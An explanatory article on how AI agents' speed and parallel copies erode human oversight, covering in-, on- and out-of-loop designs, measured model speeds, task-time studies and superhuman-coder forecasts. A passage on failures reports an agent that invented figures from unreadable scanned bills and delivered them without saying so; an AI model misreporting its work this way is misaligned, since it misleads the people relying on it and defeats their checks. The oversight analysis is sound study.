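# Removing humans from the loop: the speed of autonomous AI and the loss of oversight

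## What does it mean to take humans out of the loop, and in what sense is a machine faster?

Taking humans out of the loop means letting an automated system act without waiting for a person's decision. The loop is the cycle in every controlled process, in which information comes in, a person or a device chooses an action, the action has an effect, and the effect shows up in the next round of information. A thermostat completes the cycle without a person. A bank that holds every large transfer until a clerk signs for it keeps a person in the cycle, so the transfer moves at the clerk's pace. The choice between these designs has become more pressing with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that these agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users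 can meaningfully review them.

### Three arrangements

Imagine an online shop whose software miscalculates discounts. The company asks an AI agent to fix it, and the agent takes sixty steps to read the files, edit a few of them, run the tests and release the new version to customers.

With a human in the loop, the agent halts before each edit or command and continues only once an engineer approves. If she goes to lunch at step 12, the agent is still at step 12 when she comes back. With a human on the loop, the agent carries on unless she stops it. She can watch the steps on her screen and press a button to end the run. If she isn't paying attention, a bad repair can go through, whereas in the loop her inattention would have delayed even a good one. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve steps or intervene while the agent works. An engineer might start the job at five in the afternoon,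 go home, and find the next morning that customers have been paying the new prices since a quarter past five.

Products on sale already span this range. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before running commands or modifying files (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August 2026, the company changed that default for new sessions on its individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A second automated check now examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking for approval. Another mode removes all approval prompts, and by Anthropic's count a quarter of interactive sessions start in it.

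One job can combine these arrangements. Nuro, one of the customers that Anthropic names, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code changes in the morning, before the company merges them. Nobody reviews the agents' individual steps during the night. So one can only say whether a human is in the loop at a particular step, not for a whole system, and the most important steps to ask about are those that nobody can undo.

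Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, which each gave the human a different job. In aviation, an operator must prevent unintended harm. In the weapons debate, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, people supply labels and corrections that engineers use to train the model further. Mixing these senses causes confusion, because a person who labels a system's outputs a week later is "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense but has no power to stop anything. Authorisation is the sense that matters for speed, because waiting for it delays the system, while labelling after the event does not.

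In the weapons debate, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, clearly set out the three-way division. It sorted robotic weapons by whether they select targets and deliver force only on a human command (in the loop), under an operator who can override them (on the loop), or with no human input (out of the loop). A US policy directive of the same period grouped the last two together. Its term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with or without a supervising operator, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) explains. Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was in effect out of the loop. Similarly, the engineer's stop button gives her very little control if the agent finishes all sixty steps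 before she has read the tenth.

### Four things that "faster" can mean

Claims about machine speed run together at least four different quantities, and a human approval step damages each of them differently.

Serial speed is how fast one copy of a system gets through steps that must follow one another. Much of the discount repair is serial, because the agent cannot test an edit before making it, so adding a second agent does little to shorten the work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compares the hardware in *Superintelligence*, putting the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 cycles a second and that of a microprocessor at about 2 billion, a ratio of ten million. The machine's measured lead on real tasks, including programming, is far smaller, because brains make up for slow parts by running a great many of them at once, and a language model needs a huge number of chip operations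 for every word.

Latency is the delay between a request and its answer. A service that collects questions all day and answers them at midnight may answer a great many, but its latency is high. Distance also sets a minimum latency that faster chips can't reduce. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, according to *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), an analysis of what happens as computation speeds up. At that speed, a signal takes about 29 milliseconds to travel 6,000 kilometres one way.

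Throughput is the total work that all copies of a system finish in an hour. Sixty copies of the agent can repair sixty unrelated faults in the time that one copy needs to repair one, but the discount repair still takes just as long.

A machine can also work without breaks. Bostrom notes that brains tire after a few hours of work, while microprocessors do not. An agent that works no faster than a person but runs all 168 hours of the week does the work of 4.2 standard 40-hour weeks. This advantage is the easiest to lose, because an agent that needs human approval for every step can proceed only when someone is at work to give it.

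Two of Bostrom's categories of superintelligence are based on speed and numbers. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but faster by something like multiple orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a computer emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of the original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The physical world would seem to move in slow motion to such a mind, so it would prefer to work with digital objects. A collective superintelligence consists of "a large number of smaller intellects" whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". His example is MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one scientist of Newton's rank arises per 10 billion people, MegaEarth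 would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

Bostrom argues that speed is best for a long series of steps that must be taken in order, while many minds working in parallel are best for problems whose parts can be solved and checked separately, and for problems that need many perspectives. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at the same time find it only a little sooner than one. Sandberg gives a case where working in parallel does help. One processor needs about as many steps to add up a list as there are numbers in it, but many processors can add pairs, then pairs of those results, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a list of a thousand.

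In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so a system that only gets faster has not become more intelligent. Bostrom likewise has a separate category, quality superintelligence, for minds vastly smarter than ours. The distinction is useful here because an engineer can lose track of a faster agent even if it is no better at programming than she is.

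### From clock time to working time

A machine's speed is easier to understand when converted into human working hours, by multiplying the hours it runs by its speed relative to a human. If a system works at 30 times human speed while an engineer is away from five in the afternoon until nine the next morning, it does 480 hours of human work in those 16 hours. That is twelve 40-hour weeks. A 30-fold speedup is about one and a half orders of magnitude, which is less than Bostrom means by speed superintelligence.

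The table repeats the calculation for other absences, assuming 8 working hours in a day, 40 in a week and 2,000 in a year.

| Time the person is away | Work done at human speed | At 30 times | At 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 hours | about 21 weeks |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 hours | 5 years |
| A night (16 hours) | 2 days | 12 weeks | 80 years |
| A weekend (64 hours) | 8 days | 48 weeks | 320 years |

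Estimates of how much work a fast machine could do depend heavily on the kind of year used. Bostrom writes that an emulation running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours times a million is 8 million hours, or about 913 calendar years, which is evidently how he counts. In working years of 2,000 hours, it would be 4,000 years. Two claims about machine speed can be compared directly only if they use the same kind of year.

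The sum also assumes that the system does the whole job at the higher speed. Real jobs contain slower parts, such as a test suite with a fixed running time or a supplier who takes days to reply, and these limit how much faster the whole job can go, a rule known as Amdahl's law. This slows software work less than laboratory work or construction, since nearly everything the agent touches is digital. The sum also doesn't measure the quality of the work. If the agent misreads the discount rules in the first hour of the night, it has fifteen more in which to build on the error, which at 30 times human speed is equivalent to 450 hours of human work.

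### What speed is worth

Why would anyone want twelve weeks of work by morning? Sandberg lists four ways in which an event gains value by happening faster.

The most familiar gain from speed is more output per hour. A faster surgeon operates on more patients, and a faster agent repairs more faults. The value of the output may not rise as much as the speed, because extra supply can push down the price. A second gain is that labour-saving devices free time for leisure or, more commonly in Sandberg's view, for more work. The engineer who no longer has to repair discounts can design the next version of the shop.

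The third gain comes from order, when a result is valuable because it arrives before something else does. A doctor who diagnoses a disease early can treat it before it turns serious. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the seismic wave reaches them. An airbag's control unit determines whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. The online shop gains in this way when it closes a security hole before a thief finds it. Lastly, speed can make a result feasible. A weather forecast that would be worthless if it took years to compute is useful if it takes hours. A company might never start rewriting a twenty-year-old program if the job would occupy its engineers for a year, but might well start if it would take a weekend.

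Output and freed time grow gradually with speed, while timeliness and feasibility tend to have thresholds. An airbag that decides too slowly is useless, but once it is fast enough, further speed adds much less. Sandberg notes that dedicated electronics could already make the airbag decision in the early 1970s, and that faster computing since then has mostly gone into making the decision more sophisticated. The effect of adding a human step therefore depends on whether there is a threshold. A one-minute approval would reduce the output of the agent repairing discounts, but it would make an airbag useless.

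Sandberg observes that as work gets faster, more valuable things can be done in a given time, so wasting time becomes a more serious loss. If an agent waits while a person takes an hour for lunch, it loses one hour of work at human speed and thirty hours' worth at 30 times human speed. The pressure to stop waiting for her therefore grows with every improvement in the machine's speed, even though she is no slower than before.

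The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that machines are in theory open to human criticism, but objected that the criticism may come long after it has stopped mattering. He warned that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory example is more instructive because it unfolds over months rather than milliseconds, yet the information still reaches the owner too late to use.

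Achieving any gain on Sandberg's list in full means not waiting for a person, which also removes that person's chance to object. The value of that chance depends on whether the person would have understood the step and been right to refuse it. In the online shop, the agent's pause before the release gives the engineer time to notice that the new code applies every discount twice. Without the pause, the repair goes live an hour earlier, but the shop sells at the wrong price until someone checks.

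## How fast do AI systems work today compared with people?

Language models write text dozens of times faster than people can type, and the fastest models are thousands of times faster. On whole tasks, the speed advantage is smaller and harder to measure. Published comparisons range from about seven times human speed to more than three hundred times, depending mainly on where the researchers got the human times and whether they counted the tasks that the AI got wrong. In the best-documented case, counting those tasks removes almost all of the AI's advantage.

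### Why each token takes time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. To write a token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. The top layer yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These steps must run in order, so the time for one pass through the stack sets how fast the model can write a single text.

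How long does a trip take? A blog post from 2024, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, worked it out for the hardware of the time. Its target was the step from clock-rate comparisons like Bostrom's to the conclusion that AI thinks many orders of magnitude faster than people. A single cycle accomplishes very little. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Such delays add up to about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a layer's work. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model had around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to follow one another, so the sum is:

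200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

Fifty tokens a second is about 2,250 words a minute, roughly nine times the reading speed of most adults, which is around 250. The post understates this gap when it describes the rate as not too far from human reading speed.

The 20-millisecond figure also assumes that the operator chooses, for financial reasons, to use nearly all the arithmetic the chip can deliver, which requires large multiplications. At the post's minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, enough for about 1,100 tokens a second. To get near that speed with a large model, an operator would have to spread each layer over many chips and leave them idle much of the time, when they could have been running more copies. The figure of 50 tokens a second fairly described what companies sold in early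 2024, but it was not a physical limit.

### What companies have served since then

The programmer Willison (2026) keeps a dated log of model speeds on his weblog. Most of the rates below are suppliers' claims, but Willison measured the last one himself, timing a response of 2,409 tokens at 4.4 seconds.

| Date | Model and supplier | Tokens a second | Average time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B, on Cerebras chips | 450 | 2.2 ms |
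| October 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B, on Cerebras chips | 2,000 | 0.5 ms |
| October 2025 | SWE-1.5, from Windsurf, on Cerebras chips | up to 950 | 1.1 ms |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, from OpenAI | 1,000, later over 1,200 | 0.8 ms |
| February 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 0.06 ms |
| June 2026 | DiffusionGemma, from Google | at least 500 | 2 ms or less |

Customers usually give something up for this speed. OpenAI describes Codex-Spark as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and at launch it handled only text. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual test, GPT-5.3-Codex drew a much better pelican. The 17,000 tokens a second come from a small model of July 2024 that the start-up Taalas built directly into a chip, with its numbers rounded to as few as three bits. It produces each token in less time than the 2024 estimate allowed for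 a single multiplication, but switching to a better model requires waiting for a new chip.

In February 2026 Anthropic offered a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran the same model at 2.5 times its normal speed for six times the price, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Windsurf, which makes coding software, claimed that its SWE-1.5 model was nearly as good as the best coding models and ran 13 times faster than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. That implies Sonnet produced about 73 tokens a second, not far above the 2024 estimate. Speeds of a thousand or more tokens a second were possible by late 2025, but customers using ordinary leading models weren't getting them.

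DiffusionGemma is fast because it generates many tokens at once instead of one at a time. A diffusion model starts with a text that is all blanks and fills in some of them on each pass, so it might complete the whole text in ten passes. The passes must still run one after another.

### Does writing faster mean thinking faster?

The 2024 post concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the day thought faster than people. By the estimate it used, the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, while a leading model needed between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations for each token. At the brain's estimated rate, such a model could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, far more than the 50 that the chips delivered. The post also acknowledged that machines are much better at parallel work, since a chip can serve many requests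 in the 20 milliseconds it takes to generate one token.

This argument compares processing capacity, which is a poor guide to how soon a task gets done. An engineer's brain may do a thousand times more arithmetic than a language model while both look for the same fault, but the model could still find it first. The natural reply to the post is to compare times only on tasks that both people and models can complete, since there is nothing to compare when one side can't do the task. According to this reply, the models of 2024 finished such tasks 10 to 100 times faster than people.

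Defenders of the post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* object that, by this reasoning, a pocket calculator would think faster than a language model. They have a point, because systems tend to slow down as they become more general. A model with fewer layers answers faster, but its answers are worse. A system that matches human quality may still be slower than people. A comment under the post gives the example of chess in 1997, when programs on home computers could match the best players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. Playing at Garry Kasparov's level at a normal pace took a supercomputer, Deep Blue.

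Comparing speed by task is still the useful approach for oversight, because it shows how much work can happen before a person looks. But tokens per second alone don't determine how long a task takes. Suppose the agent that repairs the online shop's discounts in sixty steps writes 500 tokens per step, and the tests take ten minutes in all. At 50 tokens a second, it writes the 30,000 tokens in ten minutes and finishes the job in twenty. At 1,200 tokens a second, which is 24 times faster, it writes them in 25 seconds, but the job still takes almost ten and a half minutes, so the repair is less than twice as fast.

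The software around a model also affects its speed. *MBABench* (2026), a test of AI agents on spreadsheet tasks in finance, timed Opus 4.6 in different settings. The model was among the fastest of the commercial agents when it ran inside Anthropic's web product, but it was the slowest of the agents that the researchers ran through a programming interface.

### How much faster could models get?

Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that language models' response times in 2025 were nowhere near a physical or statistical limit. In one demonstration, a model on Cerebras hardware completed a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds. Gwern suggests several ways to reduce that time. Engineers could design a programming language in which whole programs take only a handful of tokens. They could shorten the model's written reasoning, or run several short attempts at once and keep the best.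 They could also strip down the model, run the chips faster with more aggressive cooling, or wire a finished model permanently into the circuits. Gwern "wouldn't be surprised" if all of these together cut the time to 10 milliseconds, about as long as a virtual-reality headset takes to redraw the scene.

That would be a further 150-fold gain, but it is a guess. Nobody has combined these methods, several of them reduce quality, and overlapping savings won't multiply. One method on the list is no longer speculative, since Taalas now sells access to a model wired into silicon. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs in milliseconds.

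An engineer who works on AI chips went much further in the comments on the 2024 post, suggesting that a large model could run one to two million times faster than a brain if each of its 175 billion connections had its own multiplier. This would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as there are on an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of the time. Another commenter objected that a single chip with one multiplier for each of the brain's 10<sup>15</sup> operations would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time signals need to cross it at the speed of light would limit a shared clock to about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of separate chips, but conceded that nobody would build the machine because the same silicon earns far more when slower systems share it.

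### Timing whole tasks

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or designing a company's landing page. They hired three professionals for each task through the freelance site Upwork and logged every keystroke, click and screen, producing 48 recordings. The workers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their recordings involved AI. Four agent systems did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on two different models.

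The agents took 88.6 per cent less time overall. On tasks that both sides completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time, which makes them about 8.5 times faster. This second comparison excludes cases where an agent finished early because it gave up. The two OpenHands versions cost $0.94 and $2.39 a task, against $24.79 for a person. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than the humans', according to programs that checked each stage of the work. The human times were observed, which is rare in this literature, though there were only three people per task and the agents date from 2025.

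A second comparison comes from Perplexity, a company that sells an AI search service, Search, and an agent, Computer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from February to May 2026 to compare 10,000 pairs of requests, each pair made up of nearly the same request typed by the same user into both products. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, while Search took 33 seconds. Search finished sooner only because it left the person to do the rest of the job. The paper estimates that a task that takes 36 minutes with Computer would take a person using Search 269 minutes, about 7.5 times as long.

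Yang and colleagues estimated the 269 minutes from the actions that Computer had taken, such as running code or creating a file. They assigned each action the minutes that an experienced person would need for it and added them up. If the agent took more steps than necessary, the estimate includes the time a person would need for the extra steps. The 36 minutes consist of 26 minutes of machine time and an assumed 10 minutes of human supervision. As a check, the researchers asked a language model to estimate the human time from the request alone, and it gave similar results. They also interviewed 25 users, whose recollections implied speed-ups of 5 to 300 times.

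Yang, the lead author, advises in a blog post reading the sizes as approximate orders of magnitude, and reports that the time advantage would vanish if the figures for minutes per action were about seven times too high. The marketing news site PPC Land, in *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*, points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity and that they compared only its own products. It also notes that the paper judges quality by whether users complained or asked again in their next message, which means that someone who accepts a polished but wrong report counts as satisfied.

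The figures of 8.5 and 7.5 are less comparable than they look, because Perplexity's includes supervision and the other does not. Without the assumed 10 minutes of supervision, Perplexity's figure would be about 10. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence for a lead of roughly this size, because they observed one directly and had no product to sell.

For some work, there is no earlier completion time to compare with. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers using coding agents, collected 44 descriptions of work that people had done in the past month only because they had an agent. Over a third involved code, languages or areas that the engineer didn't know. Only one of the 44 descriptions mentioned that the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly.

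### Why a time horizon is not a speed

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. The best models had reached about 12 hours by early 2026, meaning that they complete roughly half of the tasks that take people 12 hours. The time horizon does not depend on how long the model itself takes, although people often mistake it for a measure of speed. A model that needs twenty minutes for a 12-hour task can have the same time horizon as one that needs two days. When a model's horizon doubles, it can handle longer tasks, but it may work no faster than before.

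The time people need for a task is a better gauge of its difficulty for some jobs than for others. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary computer use, found that human completion time only partly predicted the agents' difficulties. For example, an agent that receives only occasional still images of the screen can't reliably close a moving pop-up window, which people do without thinking.

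METR's data suggest that an AI's measured speed-up depends on how well the human in the comparison knows the code. METR gave contractors some software faults that the code's maintainers had already fixed. One fault took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 and earned a quarter of the marks. An agent 8.5 times faster than the contractor on the first fault would need about nine and a half minutes, almost twice as long as the maintainer. Freelancers hired for a single task, like those in the study by Wang and colleagues, resemble the contractors more than the maintainers. AI agents are therefore probably less than 8.5 times faster than somebody who knows the job well, and on familiar work they may not be faster at all.

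### What failures do to the lead

Suppose an agent works 8.5 times faster than a person but fails at half its tasks, and a person redoes each failure from scratch. The agent's attempt takes 12 per cent of the time a person would need, and redoing the failures adds an average of 50 per cent, so the work is done only 1.6 times faster than by a person alone. A faster agent would help little, because even an instant one would only double the person's speed. If an automatic test can catch the failures, the agent can try again instead. At an average of two attempts per success, it would still be more than four times faster than the person, provided that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first.

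OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations and compared AI and human output on 220 of them. The professionals reported taking an average of 404 minutes per task, and other experts checked these times. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, which is 90 times faster. Experts who were not told which output was which preferred GPT-5's in 39 per cent of cases, and needed an average of 109 minutes to judge it.

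The researchers then imagined a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the job personally if the model's version isn't better. With M for the model's time, R for the review, w for the model's win rate and H for the human's time, the average is:

M + R + (1 − w) × H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is 1.12 times faster than doing the job without the model. A professional who keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough does slightly better, at 1.39. Four OpenAI models went through the same sum:

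| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model alone | Try once, then redo | Retry until good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o, the fastest of the four models, would have made the professional slower, while GPT-5, the slowest, saved the most time. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the speed-up would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14.

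These calculations apply a strict standard to the models. They assume that a professional redoes every task unless the model's version was better, even though experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29 per cent of the losses as bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only those, the speed-up would be about 2.2. However, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, and experts put about 3 per cent of the losses in that category.

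GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models should do better, but they still fail often enough to matter. *MBABench-2.0* (October 2026) tests current agents on building financial spreadsheets. The agents take far less time than people are estimated to need, but the best of them gets only 59 per cent right on tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45 per cent on the hard ones. The agents whose working time grows least as the tasks get harder also perform worst, so some of the speed comes from doing too little work on the harder tasks.

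These calculations hold only if somebody notices the failures. One task in the study by Wang and colleagues was to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that couldn't read the images made up plausible numbers and delivered the file without saying so. The file appears to have saved hours of work until somebody checks it against the bills.

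## What do many copies add that higher speed does not?

Extra copies of a model let an operator run more jobs at once, usually at a lower cost per token than extra speed. They also let one copy check another's work. But they do little for a job whose steps must be done in order, and each added copy tends to contribute less than the one before. Forecasts in which AI systems outpace whole companies usually multiply speed by the number of copies, so they depend heavily on how far copies and speed can substitute for each other.

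### How operators divide a stock of chips

Suppose a company's chips can generate 10 million tokens a second in total. That is enough for 200,000 copies at 50 tokens a second, or 20,000 copies at 500. In practice, the company would get fewer than 20,000 at the higher speed, because running each copy faster lowers the chips' total output.

This happens because chips spend much of their time reading memory. To produce a token, they must fetch the model's weights, the numbers set during training. One fetch can serve every copy waiting for its next token, so the cost per token falls as more copies share each fetch.

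Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a calculation by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts numbers on this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights fill 500 gigabytes and the rack reads 576 terabytes a second, so one fetch takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, serving B requests together takes whichever of these times is longer:

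reading memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

doing arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

The 869 milliseconds are for the thousand fetches that all the requests share, while the 0.5 is for reading each request's own stored text. Up to about 870 requests, memory is the limit and a newcomer adds little delay, so total output climbs. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and a newcomer only slows the others down. The formula gives these speeds:

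| Copies on the rack | Tokens a second for each | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 767 | 667,000 |
| 8,700 | 77 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 | 35 | 667,000 |

An operator who cuts the number of copies from 8,700 to 870 makes each one ten times faster and loses no output. Cutting again to 100 makes each copy only 1.4 times faster and loses five-sixths of the total output. This is probably part of why suppliers raise the price of a fast mode by more than they raise its speed.

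Real racks are slower than the formula predicts. Epoch AI compared the formula with 111 test runs and found the hardware reached 65 per cent of its rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of its rated memory speed. Each step also lost about 5 milliseconds to communication and scheduling, however few copies shared the rack. After these losses, the estimate is about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. This already includes the gain from a common technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass.

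The institute then scaled this up to the 3.4 million chips of this generation that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. For short requests, these chips could together write 20 billion tokens a second, enough for about 570 million copies at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users will accept. For requests with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, the figures fall to 6 billion tokens a second and about 170 million copies. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, they fall to 500 million tokens a second and about 14 million copies. An agent that needs a large program in its input therefore uses about as much capacity as forty agents answering short questions.

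### Ten times the speed or ten times the workers

Extra agents do not shorten the online shop's discount repair, because its steps depend on one another. If the repair takes an hour, an agent ten times faster finishes it in six minutes. Ten agents at the old speed can repair ten unrelated faults in an hour, but the single fast agent can do the same by repairing them one after another. Higher speed is therefore as useful as more agents for work that can be divided among them, and more useful for all other work.

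The exception is work with delays that the agent can't shorten. If ten repairs each need an answer from a different supplier, ten agents can wait at the same time, while a single agent, however fast, has to wait for each supplier in turn or switch between ten half-finished jobs.

Most projects can be only partly divided among workers, and economists often describe this with an exponent. If one worker does one unit of work, N workers do N<sup>a</sup> units, where a is 1 for work that can be divided perfectly and 0 for work that extra people don't help. The shortfall below N is the parallelisation penalty. Fifty workers do the work of about 15 if a is 0.7, and of about 5 if it is 0.4. Greenblatt and Lifland use this formula in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). They say 0.4 is about the lowest value they have heard of, and they believe it comes from studies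 of software engineering. At that value, it would take 316 workers to match one who is ten times faster.

Because of this penalty, an operator can finish a single large project sooner by running fewer, faster copies on the same rack. Going from 8,700 copies to 870 makes each copy ten times faster, while having a tenth as many workers reduces the combined output by a factor of only 2.5 if a is 0.4. The project then takes a quarter of the time. The change gains nothing for thousands of unrelated requests, where a is 1.

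Higher speed also reduces the total output an operator gets from a fixed budget. In *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated that a future model working at 5 times human speed could reach 125 times if its operator paid five times as much per unit of computation. Each copy would then be 25 times faster, but a budget that had paid for 125 copies would pay for only one. This exchange speeds up the project only if a is below two-thirds. With a at 0.4, the project runs 3.6 times faster, and with a at 0.7, it runs slower than before.

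### What the large forecasts assume

The best-known estimate of the number of copies comes from *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected AI companies to have tens of millions of chips by 2027, each costing about a dollar an hour. A dollar bought 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model when he wrote, so at that price the chips could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which makes the chips' output equivalent to the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He set aside half the chips for experiments, leaving the equivalent of 100 million researchers working day and night.

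A trillion tokens an hour is about 280 million a second, less than Epoch AI's lowest figure for the chips sold by the end of 2025. The weak point in the estimate is therefore the assumption that 6,000 tokens can replace an hour of a researcher's work, not the supply of tokens.

Aschenbrenner also suggests that the operator could run one million researchers at about 100 times human speed. He cites Steinhardt's rule that k³ copies can be exchanged for one that is k² times faster, with k = 5 and a starting speed of 5 times human speed. But if the 100 million are human-equivalents, they amount to only 20 million copies at that starting speed. The exchange would then leave 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, so he seems to have counted the starting speed twice.

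*AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, includes a milestone called the "superhuman coder", which combines speed and copies. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI system that completes coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. Speed here is measured by how long a task takes, not by how fast the model writes. The tasks include programming an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run. If the work were perfectly separable, the agents would provide 900 times the engineering labour, but with *a* at 0.4 they would provide about 117 times.

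Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the AI models of early 2025 were about five times faster than people on METR's tasks. Their median dates for the milestone were 2030 and 2028, respectively. They later added that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, and that a coding error had shifted one of its models by about nine months.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a companion piece, predicts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its computing power, and use another 35 per cent for experiments. Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a person thinks at 600 words a minute. Aschenbrenner's figure is 100 tokens a minute, or about 75 words, which is an eighth of Dean's. By Aschenbrenner's measure, Dean's copies would run at 400 times human speed.

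### Three imaginary companies

To examine how much faster research would go with all this labour, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three AI companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of computation on an Nvidia H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
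| Their quality | all at today's median for a leading AI company | like today's companies after rapid hiring | all at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and none of the best people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's time, 50 times its staff and only world-class people. If SlowCorp would be badly handicapped, AutomatedCorp should have a comparable advantage. Greenblatt and Lifland put that advantage at ten times or more, with a best guess of about 20.

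AutomatedCorp's fifty years represent one calendar year in which 200,000 AI researchers work at 50 times human speed. Working around the clock accounts for about a factor of three of that 50. The best guess is that the company would make twenty years' worth of algorithmic progress in that year.

The argument relies on symmetry. Someone who accepts that less labour would hurt but denies that more would help has to explain why the turning point is at today's level. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have the same number of chips. An ordinary human laboratory would seem to the aliens as the automated company seems to us, and they could doubt its advantage for the same reasons.

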